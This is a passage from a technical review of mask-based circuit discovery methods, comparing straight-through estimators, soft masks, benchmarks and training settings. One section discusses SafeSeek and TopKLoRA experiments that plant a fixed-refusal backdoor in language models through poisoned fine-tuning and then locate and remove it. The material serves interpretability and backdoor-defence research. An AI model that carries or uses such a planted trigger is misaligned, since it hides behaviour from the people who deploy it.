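| 1 | 88% | 20% |
| 3 | 29% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.7% |

A plain soft mask would be partly on in every run, whereas a straight-through mask would always be fully on or fully off. When partial values are drawn only rarely, getting a reliable gradient takes more runs, because each unit needs several partial draws. Li and Janson run each prompt 12 times per update with different masks, in batches of 60 runs.

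On both the name and year tasks, uniform sampling found circuits with a lower loss than hard concrete or ACDC did at any given size. With contrasting prompts, its 385-connection circuit for the name task had a KL divergence of 0.22, 48% lower than that of a similar-sized ACDC circuit. Edge Pruning's own code did no better than the version of hard concrete used in these comparisons.

After training with uniform sampling, all but a handful of scores were strongly positive or negative, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. With hard concrete, many scores were still near zero after 10,000 batches, but including connections with scores between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance. The scores near zero may therefore belong mostly to connections that the circuit doesn't need. This would fit another result from Bhaskar and colleagues, in which twelve random starts gave circuits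 of similar size and faithfulness, but a typical pair shared only 50% to 70% of the connections found in either.

Partial masks can also spoil learned replacement values. A constant trained while a unit is half on is optimized for mixing with the unit's real output, so it may work poorly once the unit is fully off. Li and Janson avoid this by updating a constant only on draws where the mask is exactly 0. Straight-through masks don't need this rule, because the constant has no effect while the unit is on and so gets no gradient.

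### Replacing part of each activation with noise

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, keep the soft masks but change what a partly masked unit passes on. A unit with output $z_i$ and soft mask $m_i$ sends:

$$\tilde z_i = m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the unit's outputs across the batch. The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing a signal while keeping the information needed for prediction. The loss combines the KL divergence from the full model's output with a penalty on the information that the noisy activations still carry. Turning a unit down now adds noise to its signal as well as shrinking it, so half strength is a less useful compromise. A unit with nearly constant output gets almost no noise, so the search can remove it with little effect on the model's output.

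This design doesn't force the masks to be binary. After training, the search ranks the units by soft mask and keeps as many as the researcher wants. Bian and colleagues also change what replaces the removed units' activations, using Gaussian noise in training but activations from altered prompts when testing the finished circuit. Their scores therefore combine the effects of rounding the masks, changing the replacement and choosing the units, and these effects can't be separated afterwards.

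The final circuits were nevertheless competitive. On the year task, Bian and colleagues compared their noisy masks with hard concrete ones. The noisy masks did better when the circuit kept more than about 45 of GPT-2's attention heads. Hard concrete did better on smaller circuits, although none of those reproduced the full model well. ACDC also beat the noisy masks on small circuits for this task. The method's main advantage is convenience, because training needs no contrasting prompts.

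### Training the soft and binary networks together

The remaining approach runs both networks at every step and adds their disagreement to the loss. Lin and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and their paper is one of the few to measure the gap between the two networks directly. Unlike a circuit search, their method trains the model's weights along with the mask.

Training adjusts the binary network's weights so that its output matches the soft network's. The mask also gets a gradient that pulls the soft network's output towards the binary network's. This method was used to prune ResNet-50 to 15% of its computation, and the pruned network was tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

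| Training | Soft network | Binary network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft only, then 10 epochs together | 79.91% | 76.42% | 3.49 points |
| Soft only, then 250 epochs together | 79.82% | 79.49% | 0.33 points |
| Together from the start | 80.14% | 79.77% | 0.37 points |

Rounding alone can cause a larger gap than these figures show, because in every row the weights had time to adapt to the binary mask. When Lin and colleagues trained both networks' masks as usual but never trained the weights on the binary network, that network's accuracy was 3.95%. A circuit search keeps the weights frozen, so they cannot adapt to the binary mask.

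The part of the method that would carry over to a frozen model is the gradient from the disagreement to the mask. Removing only this gradient lowered the binary network's accuracy modestly, from 79.77% to 78.30%.

On the two-unit example, this part alone isn't enough, because the two networks can agree without either being right. Suppose the −2 unit is off and the +4 unit's mask is just below 0.5, so the soft output is about 2 and the binary output is 0. Adding the squared difference between the two outputs to the loss moves the soft mask down to about 0.25. The soft output is then 1, so the gap has halved, but the exported circuit is still empty. If the mask starts just above 0.5, it moves up to about 0.75 and the exported circuit is the +4 unit alone.

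Lin and colleagues argue that the straight-through estimator gives poor masks because its gradient is too coarse, but their experiment doesn't test this. The version they label "straight-through" trains the weights on the binary network but the mask on the soft one, so its accuracy of 77.13% is little evidence about an estimator that trains the mask on the binary network.

Joint training can also include the estimator. He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, freeze an image classifier's weights while they search for a mask, which is closer to a circuit search. Their method, C-SAM, adds random noise to the soft masks and compares the resulting predictions with those of the binary network:

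$$L_{\text{consistency}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{soft}}\,\|\,p_{\text{binary}}\big)$$

A straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the binary mask. Other loss terms penalize predictions that change when the mask or the image changes slightly.

He and Chen measured robustness as the share of test images whose predictions are almost certain to stay correct under natural changes, such as a face starting to smile. Without the consistency loss, robustness on celebrity photographs fell from 74% to 67%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 82.72% to 83.37%. The robustness test used only 100 images, so chance could explain the seven-image difference. He and Chen also retrained the weights after making the mask binary, which would hide part of any gap between the trained mask and the binary one. The result gives only weak support for adding such a loss to a circuit search, and the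 loss adds considerable computation, since S2HPruner runs the network twice per step and C-SAM runs it four times.

### Gaps that remain with binary masks

A straight-through search removes the mismatch between soft and binary masks, but its final circuit can still differ from the ones it trained. The most common reason is noise. A Gumbel-sigmoid search samples a new binary circuit at every step, while the final mask is usually computed without noise and keeps every unit with a positive score.

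Suppose ten units can each produce the behaviour alone, and each is on 40% of the time. At least one is on in 99.4% of draws, so the average training loss is very low. But all ten units have negative scores, so the final circuit contains none of them.

The training error can also be higher than the final circuit's error. If the +4 unit and the −2 unit are each on 90% of the time, the average squared error in training is 1.84, mostly from draws where only the −2 unit is on. The final circuit has both units on and an error of 0.

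Lowering the Gumbel-sigmoid's temperature doesn't close the gap between the trained mask and the final circuit, because it changes only the gradient. The gap closes only if the scores move far from zero or the search reduces the noise. A simple precaution is to run the network without noise occasionally during training and record that loss alongside the noisy one.

Changing the circuit's size after training also creates a mismatch between the trained mask and the final circuit. After 12 updates in the earlier straight-through run, the +4 unit had a score of 3.26, the −2 unit had 0.12, and the error was 0. A researcher who then wanted a one-unit circuit would keep the higher-scoring +4 unit and get an error of 4. The ranking doesn't help here because the +4 unit is only useful together with the −2 unit. Training with a top-k mask at $k = 1$ would have shown that no single unit works.

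Edge Pruning's adjustable threshold, IBCircuit's ranking, and a straight-through search that ranks its scores at the end all allow this kind of resizing. OpenAI also resizes the circuits from its pruning method, but it reports the loss of the resized circuits.

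## What happens when the estimator is removed

Two studies from 2026 compared mask searches with and without the straight-through estimator and reached opposite conclusions. SafeSeek's search collapsed without the estimator. Matryoshka attribution, which ranks units using soft masks, did worse on one set of tests when its designers added the estimator.

### SafeSeek's collapse

Yu and colleagues ran their test on the fixed-refusal backdoor described earlier, which they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They trained the masks on 100 examples for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives the results, in percentages, for the clean network, which is meant to answer normally with or without the trigger.

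| | Backdoored model | Search with the estimator | Search without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed | 0 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Trigger works, familiar prompts | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trigger works, new kind of prompt | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE with trigger, familiar prompts | 2.9 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE with trigger, new kind of prompt | 3.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 72.5 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
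| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8 | 67.2 | 25.9 |
| HellaSwag (how a situation continues) | 56.6 | 57.0 | 23.0 |

The search with the estimator is the successful neuron search described earlier. Without the estimator, the network solved no maths problems. On MMLU and HellaSwag, which offer four answers per question, it scored about the 25% expected from guessing.

The backdoor score of zero is therefore meaningless, because it counts how often the network gives the attacker's refusal, and a network that writes gibberish or nothing never gives it. ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, supports this reading. Even the fixed refusal scored 2.9, but the collapsed network scored 0.0. Judged on the trigger alone, the collapsed run would look better, since it has a lower backdoor score on new prompts and removed a quarter as many neurons. Yu and colleagues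 attribute the zero to the collapse.

A search can also be set up so that removing units cannot damage the underlying model. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, and searched only the adapter's units. Switching off the whole adapter restores the original model. Removing the circuits they found stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. When the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed instructions nearly as well as one that had never been poisoned.

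Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison on safety alignment, which the model learned in ordinary training rather than from a planted backdoor. This time they masked attention heads and MLP neurons. Removing the estimator caused a partial failure. GSM8K fell to 41.9%, compared with 67.6% for the search with the estimator, and MMLU to 57.2%, compared with 64.2%. HellaSwag hardly differed, at 53.7% and 52.9%. The search also did much worse at isolating the target behaviour. GSM8K may have suffered most because it requires several correct steps in a row, whereas the other two tests only require choosing between given answers.

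### What replaced the estimator?

Yu and colleagues argue that the search cannot converge on valid masks without both the approximate gradient and the match between training and inference. They don't say what they used instead of the estimator, or whether they tested the final network with soft or binary masks. These omissions make their explanation hard to assess, although the results rule out one possibility.

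If the ablation kept the threshold and dropped only the substitute gradient, only the size penalty would change the clean network's scores. It would change them all by the same amount, so the search would remove either all of the neurons or none. The search removed 0.10% of them, so another gradient, one that differed between neurons, must have changed the scores, unless the starting scores included random noise that the paper doesn't mention.

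Training through a hard choice doesn't always require a substitute gradient. In Masiak and colleagues' adapters, each token uses only the $k$ most active units. Those units pass on their activations, so an ordinary gradient can reach the adapter's weights through them. It can't reach a selection score this way, because the score affects the network only through the choice between 0 and 1.

The replacement was more likely a plain soft mask, $m_i = \sigma(s_i)$. The sigmoid has an exact gradient, so this run would still have had a usable one. That leaves the mismatch between soft and binary masks as the explanation, but rounding should have helped here, because a clean network is supposed to keep nearly everything and rounding would set 99.9% of its masks to exactly 1.

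If every weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks counts, Llama has about 1.38 million neurons by Yu and colleagues' broad definition. After rounding, the network would be the backdoored model with about 1,400 of them missing. Losing those could wipe out its abilities only if the search had picked neurons the model cannot work without. This is possible, but the search that used the estimator removed about 5,800 neurons and did almost no harm.

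Yu and colleagues may instead have tested the network with its soft masks still in place. Then 0.10% would be the share of masks below the threshold, and the remaining 99.9% could still have been well below full strength.

### A start at half strength

The main text of the SafeSeek paper describes starting the scores at very large values, so that every soft mask is close to 1 and the model initially runs as normal. The appendix instead gives a starting score of 0.2, which makes every soft mask 0.55. With the estimator, the first forward pass is the same either way, because 0.55 is above the threshold and every neuron is fully on. The paper gives no separate settings for the run without the estimator, but if that run used soft masks and the same starting score, it began with every neuron scaled down to 55%.

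The effect would be larger than a reduction to 55% because the masks multiply. Each of Llama's MLPs uses three weight matrices, two to compute the neurons and one to compress them, and Yu and colleagues put a mask on the output of each matrix. With the same input, an MLP's output would shrink to $0.55^3$, or 17%, of its normal size.

In an attention head, the masks on the values and on the output would reduce the result to 30%. The masks on the queries and keys would also reduce the raw attention scores to 30%, which would spread attention more evenly. For example, if one of two tokens normally has a raw score 3 higher than the other, it gets 95% of the attention, but with 30% of that lead it gets 71%. Since this would happen in each of 32 layers, the network could be producing nonsense before the search has removed anything.

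Training could have repaired this given enough updates, since both the clean network's loss and its size penalty favour keeping neurons on. With Adam, each update typically moves a score by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.01. If all 100 examples formed one batch, there would have been 100 updates, enough to raise a score from 0.2 to about 1.2. The soft mask would then be 0.77, and an MLP's output would be only 45% of normal. Batches of eight would give 1,300 updates, enough to bring every mask close to 1. The paper reports the batch size for planting the backdoor but not for training the masks, and it doesn't name the optimiser.

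The milder failure in the alignment setting fits this account. Each attention head there had a single mask on its output, so a mask of 0.55 would leave 55% of the output instead of 30% and would not change where the head attends. But the loss weights also differed, so this is weak evidence.

A few inexpensive runs could separate the effect of the starting score from the effect of the estimator:

| Control run | If half-strength masks caused the collapse | If they did not |
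|---|---|---|
| Test the untrained network with every mask at 0.55 | GSM8K is already near 0 | GSM8K is near 72 |
| Train soft masks from a score of 5.0 | No collapse | Collapse |
| Round the collapsed run's masks to 0 and 1, then test again | Abilities return | Abilities stay lost |

Removing a random 0.10% of neurons would require no training and would show whether losing that many is normally harmful. Yu and colleagues ran the comparison only on Llama, although they also used Qwen3-8B in their main experiments. They also don't report how results vary across random seeds, so the collapse could be specific to one run.

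Edge Pruning and *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* both use hard concrete masks instead of the estimator, and both found circuits that performed their tasks. Removing the estimator therefore doesn't make mask searches collapse in general, so the collapse in this search must also depend on something else about it.

### How Matryoshka attribution trains soft masks

Matryoshka attribution never uses binary masks in training. At each step, Arora, Acharya and colleagues draw $k$ at random and shift every selection score by the same number $c$ so that the soft masks sum to $k$.

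The shared $c$ makes the units compete. When one score rises, $c$ has to fall to keep the sum at $k$, which lowers every other mask. Write $g_i$ for the slope of the loss with respect to unit $i$'s mask, as before. The gradient on its score is then:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = m_i(1 - m_i)\,(g_i - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \frac{\sum_j m_j(1-m_j)\,g_j}{\sum_j m_j(1-m_j)}$$

A unit's score goes up only if strengthening the unit would lower the loss by more than the weighted average $\bar g$. This gradient is exact and doesn't use a straight-through approximation.

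The four units from the earlier example have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so with $k = 2$ their masks are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. If only the third unit would help, with a slope of −1, and the others have slopes of zero, the average $\bar g$ is −0.41. With a learning rate of 1, the third unit's score rises by 0.12, the second unit's falls by 0.08, and the other two fall by 0.02 each. The two units closest to the boundary change the most, and the changes add up to zero.

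Drawing $k$ at random also means that the search measures slopes at many strengths. All scores start at zero, so on the first step every mask equals $t = k/n$, where $n$ is the number of units. Arora and colleagues prove that, for plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and many units, the average first update is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s_i] \approx -\frac{\eta}{6}\left(A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_j\right), \qquad A_i = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,g_i(t)\,dt$$

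Here $g_i(t)$ is the unit's slope when every mask equals $t$. The quantity $A_i$ is a weighted form of integrated gradients that covers the slope at every mask value from 0 (off) to 1 (on), whereas a binary forward pass gives the slope only at 0 or 1. By Li and Janson's argument about averaging slopes, soft masks should give better information here.

### The benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up to compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks, models and measures. The tasks are the name task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues report scores for twelve combinations of task and model.

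Each prompt comes with a fixed altered prompt, and units outside the circuit take the values they have on the altered one. Let $D$ be the average difference between the logit of the original prompt's right answer and that of the altered prompt's right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is:

$$f(C) = \frac{D(C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(\text{full}) - D(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that its logit difference equals the full model's.

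A method must supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. The main score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size; higher is better, with no upper limit. A second score, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the performance ratio for finding parts that help a model do a task well, and the distance for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private and score submissions on it themselves to discourage tuning to the test.

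The performance ratio gives most of its weight to large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the model, and a twentieth from circuits that keep 5% or less. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness stays near 0 until half of the model is on, then climbs to 1. Compactness, the measure of right answers that Arora and colleagues added, therefore uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size.

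The leaderboard score of 5.6 mentioned earlier is the performance ratio on the private test set with masks on connections.

### Adding the estimator to Matryoshka attribution

An appendix to the Matryoshka paper compares the soft method with several versions that use a binary top-k mask in the forward pass. One version uses the gradient of the soft top-k formula in the backward pass, and another uses the gradient of the identity. The table shows the average performance ratio on the validation set, with $k$ drawn uniformly.

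| Forward pass | Backward pass | Optimiser | Heads and MLP blocks | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Exact | Adam | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Binary | Slope of soft top-k | Adam | 1.96 | 6.88 |
| Soft | Exact | Plain gradient descent | 2.00 | 6.36 |
| Binary | Identity | Plain gradient descent | 1.70 | 6.73 |

In their ablation, Arora and colleagues conclude from the results for heads and MLP blocks that soft masks in both the forward and backward passes work best. With masks on connections, however, both straight-through versions beat the soft version trained with the same optimiser.

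Even for heads and MLP blocks, the evidence against a binary forward pass is weak. The soft version and the binary version with the soft slope each do better on six of the twelve pairs. The difference in their averages comes from two Llama pairs. On multiple-choice questions, the soft version scored 2.69 and the binary one 1.97. On the harder science questions, they scored 2.96 and 2.26.

The result on the harder science questions is also the least stable. Arora and colleagues trained the soft version with three random seeds and tested it on the public test set. The seed used for their main results scored 2.99, but the mean over all three was 2.50, so the other two averaged about 2.25, almost exactly the binary version's validation score. They don't report a spread over seeds for the binary versions. Compactness was also nearly the same, at 0.48 for soft masks and 0.47 for binary ones.

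For connections, the binary version with the soft slope does better on eight of the twelve pairs, but most of its lead comes from two Gemma pairs. Neither comparison shows a consistent advantage for soft or binary forward passes.

The identity version has a clearer weakness, because some of its runs fail completely. It scored 0.25 with Qwen on the name task, no better than a random ranking, and 0.25 with Llama on subtraction. These two failures account for about two thirds of its deficit against the soft version. Arora and colleagues call the rankings on the name task pathological.

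The version with the soft slope scored 1.55 on the same Qwen task when $k$ was drawn uniformly, but only 0.25 when small values of $k$ were drawn more often. The identity version failed with uniform draws and scored 1.52 with the draws that favoured small circuits. This looks more like instability than a fixed inability to learn the task.

The paper doesn't explain the failures. One possible cause is a pair of heads that work only in sequence. Once both are off, a search with binary masks cannot turn them back on, whereas with soft masks of 0.5, each head still has a gradient of half its full size. The starting scores could also matter if they are all equal, as in the soft method, because tie-breaking would then decide the first binary circuit.

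The effects of adding random noise to the forward pass partly fit this explanation, since noise would occasionally switch such a pair on. Gumbel noise raised the identity version's score from 0.25 to 1.45 on the Qwen task and from 0.25 to 1.19 on subtraction. But it lowered that version's average over all twelve pairs from 1.70 to 1.46, and it lowered the score of the version with the soft slope on every pair.

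Other parts of the method matter more than whether the forward pass is binary. When Arora and colleagues blocked the gradient through $c$, so that the units no longer competed during the backward pass, the average for heads and MLP blocks fell from 2.06 to 1.39. Training for ten times as many steps raised the average to 2.30. An older soft mask, a sigmoid with a falling temperature and a size penalty, scored 1.48, and a version of Edge Pruning adapted to heads and MLP blocks scored 1.35. The binary top-k version scored 1.96, higher than both estimator-free methods. Matryoshka attribution's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the top-k formula and the random sizes, and much less from avoiding the estimator.

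### Why the two tests need not conflict

A mask of 0.5 has different effects in the two methods. SafeSeek multiplies a neuron's output by its mask, so a mask of 0.5 halves the output. Matryoshka attribution mixes a unit's output on the original prompt with its output on the altered prompt. If a unit outputs 10 on the original prompt and 8 on the altered one, a mask of 0.5 gives 5 in SafeSeek and 9 in Matryoshka attribution. Mixing keeps whatever the two prompts have in common at full strength, so later layers receive inputs much closer to their usual ones.

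This difference probably makes soft masks safer in Matryoshka attribution, but it can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues used zeros in place of the altered prompt's activations in both training and testing, and the soft method still did well. Those runs also began with every unit at the same partial strength, on average about one half. A soft search can therefore start from a weakened network and still learn which units matter.

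Those runs differed in applying binary masks for the final test. Even if training leaves a useful unit at a strength of 0.6, the test resets it to 1. If Yu and colleagues tested their network with its soft masks still in place, any useful units that training had weakened stayed weakened. The unreported testing procedure is therefore at least as important as the starting score.

SafeSeek needs one circuit, so every score has to end up on the correct side of a fixed threshold, whereas Matryoshka attribution needs only the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all the scores in Matryoshka attribution would not change the result.

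A ranking can be useful even when no binary circuit behaves like the network in training. In the earlier example, one unit adds 4, another subtracts 2, and the target is 2. With $k = 1$, soft top-k can set the masks to 2/3 and 1/3, which gives $4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$. The best single unit has a squared error of 4. The training-inference gap remains, but the ranking puts the +4 unit first, and the benchmark scores the circuit produced by cutting the ranking.

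The loss may matter too. Arora and colleagues trained the masks in their estimator comparison to maximize the logit difference, whereas SafeSeek's clean network has to reproduce the full model's normal answers. Soft masks can also learn to match a model. When Arora and colleagues trained their rankings with a KL loss instead, the performance ratio averaged 0.98 over ten tasks, close to the 1 that a perfectly faithful circuit would score at every size. But they didn't test the straight-through versions with that loss.

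MIB would also fail to detect the kind of damage seen in SafeSeek. It compares the logits of two possible answers on prompts from a single task, so a circuit can score well after losing the ability to write a sentence or solve a maths problem. Neither paper reports training SafeSeek's clean mask with soft top-k and testing the binary result on GSM8K and MMLU, which would show whether soft masks can also protect a model's general abilities.

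## Training settings and the signs of a failing run

A mask search can fail because of its settings even when the loss and the estimator are sound. SafeSeek's collapse, for example, may have come partly from a starting score. Few papers report enough settings for others to repeat the search. Yu and colleagues give no learning rate, temperature, starting scores or loss weights in the published DiscoGP paper. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports the settings for OpenAI's pruning method much more fully.

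### OpenAI's settings

OpenAI's researchers searched for circuits in small transformers trained on Python code. They put a mask on each neuron, each attention channel and each number that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. They also clipped the gradients, lowered the learning rate linearly over the run and kept every score between −1 and 1.

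| Setting | Starting value for tuning |
|---|---|
| Average starting score | 0.1 |
| Random spread of starting scores | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 |
| Adam's memory for squared gradients ($\beta_2$) | 0.95 |
| Temperature of the backward slope | 1 |
| Penalty per unit kept | 0.0001 |

These values are only starting points for an automatic tuning program called CARBS, which runs 32 rounds of eight searches for each combination of model and task. For the paper's 20 tasks, that is 5,120 searches per model. The researchers found that results were generally poor in the first rounds and improved dramatically towards the end, so anyone who copies the table and runs one search will probably get a poor circuit.

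Tuning also affects comparisons between methods, because a method given 256 tuning attempts has a large advantage over one run once with its default settings.

### Starting scores and the learning rate

Adam moves a score with a steady gradient by about one learning rate per update, so we can roughly estimate how long a unit takes to switch off. The three learning rates below are OpenAI's starting value, SafeSeek's, and the one in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, which uses hard concrete masks.

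| Starting score | Updates to reach zero at 0.003 | At 0.01 | At 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 333 | 100 | 33 |
| 5.0 | 1,667 | 500 | 167 |

A score that starts at 5.0 can cross the threshold sooner, because the sigmoid gets steeper as the score falls, which makes Adam's steps larger. Decaying the learning rate linearly to zero halves the total distance a score can travel. If the rate starts at 0.003, a score that starts at 1.0 would only just reach the threshold in a run of 667 updates.

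A high starting score keeps every unit on for longer. If the loss only measures how closely the masked model matches the full model, the updates during that time are wasted, because the loss has no gradient until a unit switches off. OpenAI's loss is less affected because it measures error on the task itself, which usually has a gradient even when every unit is on.

Starting the scores just above the threshold gets to the informative part of the run quickly, but many units may switch off almost together. If only the penalty moved the scores, 95% of the units would cross zero within about 13 updates of each other with OpenAI's starting values. A wider random spread of starting scores makes this more gradual, but which units switch off first then depends on chance.

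Adam also changes what a ranking of units by score reflects, because the scores then depend more on how consistently a unit's gradient pointed one way than on how large the gradient was. In the earlier two-head example, plain gradient descent raised the strong head's score far more than the weak head's, and Adam would have removed most of that difference.

### Setting and ramping the penalty

With a penalty of 0.0001 per unit, removing a unit lowers the total loss only if the task loss rises by less than 0.0001. Under Adam, the penalty's size matters only relative to the rest of the gradient, so the score of a unit with no effect on the task falls at about the same speed whether the penalty is 0.0001 or 1.

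A ramp, which raises the penalty gradually to protect the model early in training, slows the first steps under plain gradient descent but not under Adam when the penalty is the only gradient. It starts to help once some units are off and the loss also contributes a gradient. A small penalty at that point lets any unit with a noticeable effect come back on, and a larger one later removes the marginal units.

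If the loss only compares the circuit with the full model, the ramp in the penalty weight should not start at exactly zero. With every unit on and no noise in the masks, the circuit would already match the full model, so the masks would not change. OpenAI's method keeps the penalty weight fixed within each run, so it provides no evidence about ramps.

### Temperature, clamping and clipping

The temperature and the clamping limits have to suit each other. Limits of −1 and 1 suit a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 0.1 the slope used in the backward pass would be about 5,500 times smaller at either limit than at the threshold. Under plain gradient descent, a unit at either limit would then barely move, despite the clamp.

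Clipping limits the damage from a single extreme gradient, such as the one that appears when a vital unit switches off. Adam scales each score's steps using a running average of its squared gradients, so one spike makes later steps for that score smaller. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, a gradient 100 times the normal size keeps the steps below half their normal size for about 1,000 updates, once the spike's immediate effect has passed. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the steps return to about 90% of their normal size within 150 updates. OpenAI's researchers call clipping essential, but they tested this when training the language models, not the masks.

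Weight decay has little effect at these settings. With a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay of 0.001, it would remove only about 3% of a score over 10,000 updates. It pulls scores towards the threshold at zero, which makes units easier to flip on or off but doesn't switch them off.

### Every unit stays on, or every unit switches off

If the number of active units stays at its maximum, the average score shows why. If the average is falling steadily, the scores have not reached the threshold yet, and the run needs a lower starting score, a higher learning rate or more time. If scores are rising or stay at the upper clamp, the penalty is too weak compared with the loss. If scores don't change, the cause is usually a bug, such as a penalty on the binary count with no estimator to give it a gradient.

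In the opposite failure, the number of units left on drops suddenly and the loss jumps to that of a fully ablated model. This happens when the scores cross the threshold together or the penalty outweighs the loss. The search may recover by itself, as it did in the two-head example, but it may not if units work in sequence. In OpenAI's setup, a neuron's output passes through the masks on what its block writes to the residual stream. If those masks are all off, the neuron's own mask cannot affect the model's output, so the neuron's only gradient comes from the penalty.

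Waiting is unlikely to help in that case, so it is better to go back to a checkpoint from before the drop and continue with a smaller penalty. A top-k mask prevents an empty circuit, but it can still select units that are useless without the ones it leaves out.

### Units that flicker

Some units keep switching on and off long after the rest have settled. The best measurements of this come from quantisation-aware training, which uses the same straight-through estimator to train a network while rounding its weights to a few allowed values. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis et al., 2022) explains the mechanism with a single weight whose best value lies between two allowed ones.

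Suppose a weight can only be 0 or 1 and its best value is 0.9. At 1 the weight is slightly too large, so a small gradient pushes the underlying number down. At 0 it is much too small, so a gradient nine times larger pushes the number back up. The weight therefore spends about nine updates at 1 for every update at 0, and its average is about 0.9 although its value never settles. A mask behaves the same way if the loss would be lowest with the unit at 90% strength. If the best strength is above 1, the score keeps rising and the unit stays on.

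Lowering the learning rate makes the swings smaller but no less frequent, so a learning rate that decays to zero may leave a flickering unit on whichever side of the threshold it happens to be when the run ends. Replacing the backward slope with a more elaborate one doesn't stop the swings either.

Nagel and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, with its weights rounded to eight levels, and found that 4.93% of the weights were still oscillating at the end of training. They tested two remedies. Dampening adds a loss term that pulls each underlying weight towards its rounded value and so away from the threshold. Freezing fixes a weight at the value it has held most often once it flips more frequently than a set limit. The accuracies below exclude a side effect on batch normalisation, which GPT-2 and Llama don't use.

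| Treatment | Weights still oscillating | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.93% | 69.50% |
| Moderate dampening throughout | 0.21% | 69.96% |
| Strong dampening throughout | 0.01% | 68.57% |
| Moderate dampening, ramped up | 1.63% | 70.37% |
| Strict freezing throughout | 0.06% | 69.18% |
| Freezing that grows stricter | 0.04% | 70.33% |

The two freezing runs ended with almost equally few oscillating weights, but the run with strict freezing from the start was more than a point less accurate because it fixed many weights before training had found good values for them. Dampening added about a third to the training time and freezing added almost nothing, so freezing late in the run is the remedy to try first in a circuit search.

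Another of their experiments is relevant to interpreting a finished mask. They took the trained network and redrew each oscillating weight at random, with the probability of each value proportional to the time the weight had spent there. The average training loss was 1.355, compared with 1.357 before the redraw. The final positions of those weights were therefore no better than a random draw. Optimising only the oscillating weights lowered the loss to 1.307.

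The same could be done for a mask by fixing the settled units after training and searching over the few that still switch on and off, testing every combination if there are ten or fewer. This would also handle the earlier example of two heads that can each do the job alone. Freezing would keep both because each is on most of the time, but a direct test would show that one is enough. Units whose status is still unclear after this are worth listing separately from the circuit.

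Oscillation isn't always harmful. Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, induced it in two image classifiers. At three bits and above, their networks matched the accuracy of ordinary quantisation-aware training, and they stayed close to full-precision accuracy when rounded to more bits than the target. But they wanted weights that tolerate different kinds of rounding, while a circuit search has to decide which units belong in the circuit. Flips early in a search help explore which units to keep, but late flips leave the circuit undecided.

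Saving checkpoints is a simpler precaution. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, reports the saved circuit with the highest validation accuracy instead of the last one. The paper measures that circuit's final accuracy on separate test data, which matters because the highest validation accuracy among many checkpoints will overestimate the circuit's true accuracy.

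### Units that cannot come back

The penalty keeps lowering the score of a unit that is already off, because the straight-through estimator still passes a gradient to that score. Without the sigmoid factor, and with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, a unit that switched off 1,000 updates ago could have a score near −10. If the circuit later needs that unit, the unit would take roughly another 1,000 updates to switch back on. The sigmoid factor slows the score's fall, but under plain gradient descent it also slows the recovery.

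A run may be failing if no unit has switched back on for hundreds of updates while the removed units' scores keep falling. The loss may have levelled off well above the full model's. Units also stop switching on and off once a run has found a good circuit, so one way to distinguish the two cases is to raise a few removed units' scores to just above zero and check whether they stay on.

Clamping prevents the problem. With OpenAI's limits and a learning rate of 0.003, any removed unit can return within about 333 updates, although this number grows as the learning rate decays.

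### One type of unit absorbs the penalty

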